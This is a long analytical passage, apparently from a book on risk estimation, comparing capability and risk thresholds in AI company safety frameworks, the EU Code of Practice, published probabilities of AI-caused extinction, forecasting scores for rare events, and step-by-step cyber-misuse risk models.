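A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm that somebody will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

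AI companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate what will happen once people have it. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a company deciding whether to train or release a model will "necessarily accept some level of risk". This is still true when the company uses a capability threshold. It goes ahead without the extra safeguards if the model is below the threshold, and with them if the model is above it, so it accepts the risk that remains in each case.

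They would rather companies worked in the other direction, first stating how much risk is tolerable, then tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally looking for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that its model leads to an attack killing a thousand people, and it believes that 20 groups a year have the will and means to try. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 200,000. If safeguards would stop nine out of ten attempts, the company can accept a model that would raise that chance by 1 in 20,000 without them. It would set its capability threshold at the test score it thinks corresponds to an increase of 1 in 200,000, and require the safeguards above that score.

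Nobody could reverse this calculation from the test score alone, because the same threshold would allow ten times the risk if there were 200 such groups instead of 20. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. They think this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. It can also lead a company to unknowingly accept far more risk from one ability than from another.

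The argument shows that a company with a capability threshold accepts some risk, but not that the company has estimated that risk, even privately. A driver who keeps to the speed limit accepts some chance of killing a pedestrian, and may never have wondered what it is. An AI company might likewise copy a competitor's threshold, or choose the level at which its staff begin to feel uneasy. A critic can then ask how much risk the threshold allows and whether the company is content with it, but may find that nobody at the company knows.

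### How much risk the companies say they will accept

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that explain how each company manages catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

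Several companies describe the severity of the harms they want to prevent. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta lists outcomes to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind mentions a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define either part of the phrase. A severity without a probability doesn't set a limit on risk. For example, xAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it would accept a 10% chance of a hundred deaths, or a one-in-a-million chance.

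Two companies come closer to a risk matrix. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from Low to Very High, and NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times "observability". If NVIDIA's factors are scores on ordinal scales, multiplying three of them is no more reliable than multiplying two.

Stelling and colleagues make their own version of the hidden-probability argument. They write that companies without an explicit risk tolerance "implicitly define acceptable risk through their choice of mitigations", which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. This is more careful than Jones's claim about ratings, because they say only that the choice fixes an accepted level of risk and leave open whether anyone at the company knows what that level is.

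The graders gave each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% and took weighted averages, so a framework that scored 22% isn't twice as good as one that scored 11% in any clear sense. They read only the frameworks, so they may have missed better practice inside the companies. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But none of the twelve documents states an accepted probability, and that finding doesn't depend on the grading.

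### What the EU accepts as an estimate

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code asks for estimates of serious risks but is relaxed about their form. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the contents may be numerical, verbal or something in between. The Code's examples include these:

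- a verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a verbal matrix entry, such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high";
- a numerical matrix entry, with a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage.

The second example is almost the same as what the emergency committee wrote about its dam. It gives a regulator more information than "moderate" does because it separates likelihood from severity, but it is as vague as "unlikely".

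The Code also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. A margin is easier to apply to a number than to a rating such as "moderate", which a company has no obvious way to divide. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the tests might understate the risk fivefold, the company should stop at an estimate of 1 in 50,000.

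The same paper warns people who want the Code to require figures that numerical scores, though easier to compare and add up, can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. This is a particular risk when people use the scores to compare different kinds of danger or to divide up resources. Koessler and colleagues recommend risk thresholds partly for those two purposes. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard and spend its safety budget consistently.

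Both papers can be right. A common unit helps only if the errors in the estimates are smaller than the differences between the dangers. If a company puts cyberattacks at 10 expected deaths a year and biological weapons at 30, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of 100, the comparison is of little use. If the figures are 10 and 100,000, the comparison still holds despite errors that large. Readers can tell which case they are in if the company publishes ranges, but not if it rates both risks "moderate".

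### What a release reveals

Outsiders might hope to learn more from what a company does than from what it writes. Consider a hypothetical company that expects to gain $50 billion by releasing a model. The release might also cause a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. By the threshold rule for spending on safety, with the gain in place of the safeguard's cost, a company that counts the whole loss should release the model only if

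p < $50 billion / $10 trillion = 0.5%,

where p is the amount by which the release raises the chance of catastrophe.

But the company wouldn't pay for the whole catastrophe. If it is worth $100 billion, that is the most its owners can lose, or 1% of the total cost. Counting only its own gains and losses, the company would expect to profit from the release whenever p was below 50%. If its owners stood to lose less than $50 billion, the release would be profitable even if catastrophe were certain.

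The limit also changes if the company counts benefits to other people, or if it could have delayed the release. In the last row of the table, the company releases the model immediately rather than accept a delay that would cost $5 billion and halve the danger.

| What the company takes into account | Releasing makes sense if p is below |
|---|---|
| Its own gain and the whole loss | 0.5% |
| Its own gain and 1% of the loss | 50% |
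| Its own gain, $500 billion in benefits to others and the whole loss | 5.5% |
| The whole loss, with a delay as the alternative | 0.1% |

The same release is therefore compatible with limits that differ by a factor of 500, even if we accept the dollar figures. Knowing which row applied would still give only an upper limit.

The release is even weaker evidence of how dangerous the company thinks AI is in general. Its managers might believe that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whatever they do, because competitors will build similar models, and that their own release would raise this to 10.4%. The extra expected loss is $40 billion, which is less than the gain, so they could count the full loss, be thoroughly alarmed, and still release the model.

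An outsider can still ask the company about the calculation. If its managers say that they count harm to everyone, and that delay was possible on the terms in the last row, they need to believe that p is below 0.1%. The managers can then say whether "very low" meant below 0.1%.

### The case for words and the critics' answer

Stelling and colleagues quote some companies' reasons for avoiding figures. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned AI as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", so it attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them. Cohere leaves out certain dangers, such as AI that copies itself, because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature. Meta says it hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries that fixed thresholds could put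 a company at a commercial disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The point about evidence is serious. Ziosi and colleagues agree that there are no relevant historical data on humans losing control of AI, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as clear estimates. Numerical models of AI misuse are still at an early stage. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk so unreliable that they want risk thresholds only to inform decisions, and they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

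However, uncertainty about the size of a risk is a poor reason not to say how much of it one would accept. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 for nuclear plants is a decision about how much risk the public should have to bear, and it would be the same even if nobody had ever estimated the risk from a particular reactor. An AI company could publish such a limit while admitting that it cannot yet show that its models meet it. Setting a limit involves no claim about what the evidence shows, so the charge of false precision has little force against it.

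Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever it found is acceptable, and it lets outsiders notice when standards slip. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by comparing the pace of progress with that of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Stelling and colleagues record that the next version of its framework used "historical rates" for the comparison and dropped the example. Readers could see the change because the earlier version contained a number.

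Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numerical limits can encourage companies to underestimate risk. A company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000 has a strong incentive to produce an estimate of 1 in 20,000, much as NASA's managers turned a goal into a probability. A company that must rate its own risk "low" before a release has a similar incentive, and there is no arithmetic for others to check. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the limits, because most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company.

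## Explicit probabilities of AI catastrophe

AI companies rarely say how probable a catastrophe is, but many researchers, forecasters and officials do. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance at only 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard probability estimates for existential risk, which in most of their examples means human extinction. They don't mind people forecasting it as an academic exercise, or companies using the forecasts privately.

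### The case against using the figures

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Car insurers, for example, might use drivers in the same city, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which reference class they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. People have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

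The forecaster could also reason from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

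Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has only her own judgement, and other people can trust it only because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could demonstrate skill at this kind of forecast. They also object on political grounds that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes them an explanation, which it can't give by citing a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10%.

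Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules might add to this bias. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so they think a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should report a figure near the top of it.

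The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. As they note in a footnote, the best report under such a score is the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. But she also needs that mean to calculate expected loss, because the one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% already contributes 3.3 percentage points. The score hasn't made her exaggerate, though a reader might mistake 3.4% for her typical guess.

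### What forecasters and surveys report

The figures that Narayanan and Kapoor examine most closely come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as reported by Narayanan and Kapoor.

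| Group | A quarter gave less than | Median | A quarter gave more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read on the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates differ by a factor of eight. The experts' upper quartile and the superforecasters' lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds, according to the tournament's report. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that extended well beyond AI.

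The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting other participants' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could use the published medians to predict what others will say, and the estimates might then converge without any new evidence.

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of very improbable events and answered in odds instead of percentages. Their median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. Because the follow-up introduced the examples and the new answer format together, it is hard to say which mattered more.

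This is evidence against the idea that people already hold a probability, even if they have never stated it. Someone with even a rough credence of 5% shouldn't answer "1 in 15 million" because the form of the question has changed. But most of these respondents had probably never thought about the question before, and specialists who have worked on it for years may give more consistent answers.

The wording of a question also affects specialists' estimates. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and gave a median of 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10%. Any catastrophe caused by loss of control would also count under the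 first question, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, but a policymaker who quotes either figure should know that it partly reflects the wording.

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only aggregate researchers' opinions. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that most respondents share. They object less to the tournament because its report includes the participants' reasons. They say policymakers who rely on any of its figures should use the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters predict better than subject experts.

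Later results weaken that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy. The superforecasters and the specialists did about equally well on them overall. The sample is small and none of the questions was about extinction, but these results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3% on the basis of forecasting skill.

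### The critics' own numbers

Jones replied to critics of cyber risk figures that their own ratings also rest on rough private estimates, and the same reply seems to apply here. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered that readers interpret words like "negligible" very differently. She asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates the other policies suit.

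In their essay, they remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That would imply a threshold of about 0.015%, or roughly 1 in 6,700. The superforecasters' median is 25 times that threshold, and the AI experts' median is 200 times.

It would be unfair to attribute an estimate of 0.015% to them, because the remark gives a rough upper limit for using a label, they may not apply that label to themselves, and "about a thousandfold" may have been rhetorical. Still, they could hardly have made the remark without some sense of the relative sizes of different probabilities.

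But they could concede all this and keep their conclusion. They say they largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They deny that these particular probabilities are good enough to justify government policy. Showing that they have rough credences of their own doesn't make anyone's credences more reliable.

Hickman therefore needed to show that stating the figures is useful, and her best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Readers who followed the forecast could see opinion changing,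 which was hard to piece together from the headlines.

The example shows the value of updating a forecast regularly when new evidence arrives every week and the outcome is known within months. Neither condition holds for forecasts of extinction by 2100, though Hickman argues that new laws, benchmark results or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could also change estimates of AI risk.

Another of her examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, that explicit probabilities can expose a contradiction. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic's estimate of existential risk would rise to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes 1 in 100,000 to the sceptic's overall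 probability, which is already ten times the original estimate.

Hickman describes the rise as tenfold, so "one in a thousand" may be a mistake for "1 in 100,000", which would remove the contradiction. If she had described the sceptic's views only in words, the error would not have been visible, as with the dam committee's four chances of collapse.

### Policies that need no probability

Narayanan and Kapoor's way around the numbers is to adopt policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is close to zero. By the threshold rule for safeguards, a policy that costs C, brings other benefits worth B and removes a share r of the chance p of a loss L is worth adopting when

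B + rpL > C.

If a policy's ordinary benefits, B, exceed its cost, C, and it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, it is worth adopting whatever the probability of catastrophe, p. For example, a government might spend $1 billion on securing the software of hospitals and power companies and save $1.5 billion in ordinary cybercrime. Its officials could approve the programme without any opinion about extinction, and nobody could infer a probability from their decision.

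It doesn't work for policies whose ordinary costs exceed their ordinary benefits, and those are the ones people argue about. Suppose restrictions on AI development would have a net cost of $800 billion and would remove a tenth of the chance of extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at Posner's $2 million each gives a loss of $16 quadrillion. A government that rejects the restrictions on expected-loss grounds must then believe that

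p < $800 billion / (0.1 × $16 quadrillion) = 0.05%.

The superforecasters' median is more than seven times this limit and the AI experts' median is sixty times it, while the techno-optimist's ceiling of 0.015% is below it. With these invented costs, someone could consistently reject the restrictions if they accepted the techno-optimist's ceiling, but not if they accepted either median.

The figures also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor worry so much about reliability. They ask why it should matter if officials believe the risk is 1% when it is really 0.01%, since both sound low. With a loss of $16 quadrillion, a 1% chance means an expected loss of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, while a 0.01% chance means $1.6 trillion. An official who calls both risks "very small" would miss a difference that could justify stopping AI development.

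Rejecting the restrictions only requires p times r, the amount by which the restrictions would lower the chance of extinction, to be small. In this example, it must be below 0.005 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, which makes r negative, so they can meet that limit at any value of p. They are still comparing probabilities, because their view implies that extinction is more likely with restrictions than without them.

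A reader commenting on the essay objected that if the evidence is too thin to say how likely extinction is, it may also be too thin to say that restrictions make it likelier. But people can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as a driver knows that worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing the odds of one. The claim that restrictions make extinction likelier still needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor left for a later essay.

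Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection also avoids the limit. If a government rejects restrictions because it couldn't justify them to the people they would burden, its decision implies nothing about p, just as a company's decision to train its staff implies nothing about phishing if the company does it because the law requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they leave out the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. No estimate of p will settle who should bear that burden. Someone who fears AI could answer that unrestricted development also imposes something on people who never agreed to it, and that they could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe.

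Choosing only policies that help at every probability also rules out any policy that wouldn't help at the bottom of the range. If the risk is really 5%, a government that has only secured its hospitals may have left most of the danger in place. The worst-case rule that fits Ellsberg's urn has the opposite effect, because it makes the choice depend on the top of the range. Both rules work without a single probability, but someone still has to decide where the range ends.

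### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can identify a good forecaster of extinction rests partly on a calculation. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they judge. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. Each judges a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

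According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable".

The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores comes from luck with ordinary events, such as whether something with a 50% chance happens, which far outweighs the effect of G's small errors on rare events. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out because they get identical scores for every event with a true chance of 1% or more.

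The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01, and take an event whose true probability p is below it. If the event happens, F falls behind G by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't, F gains about ε − p. F's expected lead from this one event is therefore about

ε − p − p × ln(ε/p).

The average of this over all values of p between 0 and ε is ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck affects it, also comes to about ε/4. After n rare events, F's expected lead is nε/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of that. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

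n = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080.

About 1,080 shared questions are enough if all of them concern events with a true chance below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred concerns an event that rare, so F and G need about 108,000. With the Brier score, the two figures are about 800 and 81,000. These are approximations, since only about five of the 1,080 rare events would happen and a single surprise could change the result, but they are far below a hundred million or a trillion.

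Larger errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. Suppose the first gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her figures were right, there was only a 5% chance of seeing none. The same record can't confirm the second forecaster's figures, because if each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance, almost certainly none would happen either.

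Somebody could therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events by collecting enough questions about them. The forecasting tournament behind the rounding experiments had only 380 questions, so collecting a thousand on rare events would be a large undertaking. It may still be feasible, because insurers and safety regulators see many kinds of rare failure every year.

Even someone with a perfect record on such questions might not be able to forecast extinction. They could learn to forecast dam failures or stock market crashes by looking up how often these have happened and adjusting a little, but extinction has no such past frequency to look up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an election forecaster's accuracy wouldn't make anyone believe her if she announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

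The scored events are also unrelated to one another, so luck averages out over a thousand of them. Estimates of AI extinction mostly depend on a few shared assumptions, such as whether advanced systems will pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. Two forecasters could do equally well on all thousand questions and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of 100, because they disagree about that one assumption.

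A test on rare events can still count against a forecaster. If events she gives a 1% chance happen only one time in 10,000, we have reason to distrust her 1% for extinction too, because she may have a habit of never going lower. Passing the test would rule out this habit, but her view of AI could still be wrong.

### Building an estimate step by step

The tournament asked people for an overall figure. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published estimates of a different kind, which start with the separate steps of a cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from amateurs who redirect invoices to governments that steal secrets. For each type, they calculated

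yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The models break down the chance of success into the stages of an attack, using a standard catalogue of what hackers do. One model covers groups of about ten criminals who break into small companies through a public website, steal and lock up their data, and demand around $100,000. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies together the chances of each stage succeeding, given that the previous one has.

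The researchers first used crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate the damage without AI. A specialist reviewed each model. To estimate how AI would change each factor, the researchers then used two existing tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. An expert would look at a task from one of the tests and estimate, for example, how many criminals would attempt the attack if AI could do that task and all the easier ones but nothing harder.

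Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom the researchers approached agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and then answered again. Because the model of attacks on small companies required 50 sets of estimates from each expert by itself, the researchers used human estimates only for that model. For the other eight models, they used the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

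A computer then drew values at random from the ranges many thousands of times, each time taking the whole set from a single expert. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, and AI able to do every task in the two tests increased it further.

Murray and colleagues don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, and their results show why. In the one model that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than the imaginary experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human estimates also had such a long upper tail that the average simulated loss was higher than three-quarters of the individual results. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that criminals can get round any safeguards on the AI.

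In two models, AI reduced the damage. The imaginary experts had argued that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They had also given narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average by cutting off the long upper tail. At least part of the reduction was therefore an artefact of how Claude filled in the ranges. The researchers could trace it because every factor had its own number.

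Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of whether reviewers notice mistakes in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to an expert. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and one model, and it shows only that he could spot deliberately introduced errors.

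### What the steps add

The main benefit Murray and colleagues claim for numbers is that they let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Suppose two analysts call the threat to small companies "medium". Both expect 100 groups of attackers, a 5% chance that each attempt succeeds and $200,000 of damage from each successful attack. One expects ten attempts per group each year and the other expects forty, so they estimate yearly damage of $10 million and $40 million. Anyone comparing the models can see that the whole difference comes from the number of attempts. The analysts can then look for evidence about how often such groups attack.

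The experts' answers support the claim. They agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI's assumed ability increased. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. From these answers, a researcher who could fund only one more study would know to study quantities.

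Murray and colleagues go too far when they say that qualitative assessments alone can't show where analysts disagree. If two analysts described each step in words, and one called a step "likely" and the other "unlikely", they would find their disagreement. But two analysts who differed only over whether to expect ten or forty attempts might both write "frequent". Analysts also couldn't tell from words alone whether a disagreement about one step mattered to the total.

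Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that risk modeling needs scenarios to give a full picture of the risk and estimates to help people weigh one danger against another. The tournament had both to some extent, because participants wrote out their reasons, but their estimates didn't have to follow from those reasons.

| | Tournament estimate | Cyber misuse model |
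|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Yearly damage from one type of attack |
| What goes in | Each participant's overall judgement | Crime data, AI test results and an estimate for each step |
| What comes out | One percentage per person | A spread of possible losses |
| How events could count against it | Extinction would leave nobody to check, and survival to 2100 fits any low figure | Yearly losses that don't change as predicted |

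A tournament estimate still imposes some discipline, because participants have to agree on a definite event and date and give consistent figures. Someone can say "AI could be catastrophic" without specifying an event or a date. But a figure of 3% on its own doesn't include the reasoning behind it or show how much of it reflects evidence and how much ignorance. Lohn's separate measures of belief and plausibility were meant to show that difference.

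A step-by-step model can fail in ways that an overall figure can't. One is that errors in the individual steps multiply. If a catastrophe requires seven steps and an analyst gives each a 70% chance, the total is 8.2%. If she lowers each to 50%, the total falls to 0.8%, although no single change is dramatic. The cyber researchers also treat some factors as independent when they probably aren't. For example, a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but their models don't link the two.

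The method works best for cybercrime because it has a baseline. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, that is strong evidence against the model. They hope to apply the method to humans losing control of AI too, but they acknowledge that loss of control has no comparable baseline. Experts would be estimating every step of an event that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would apply to each step, not only to the overall estimate.

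Another problem is that nobody can list every way AI might cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main limitation of current risk analysis. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group should keep writing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

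Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to reduce both complacency and panic, since a frightening story may look less probable once an underwriter has to price every part of it. They don't claim that the list of scenarios would ever be complete. If the estimates are right and the scenarios don't overlap, their sum is a lower limit on the total risk, because it leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. A government could use a lower limit of 0.1% to justify the $800 billion restrictions, which are worth their cost at any probability above 0.05%. But a total of 0.01% wouldn't justify rejecting them unless the government also judged the risk from everything missing from the list, which would again require somebody's overall judgement.
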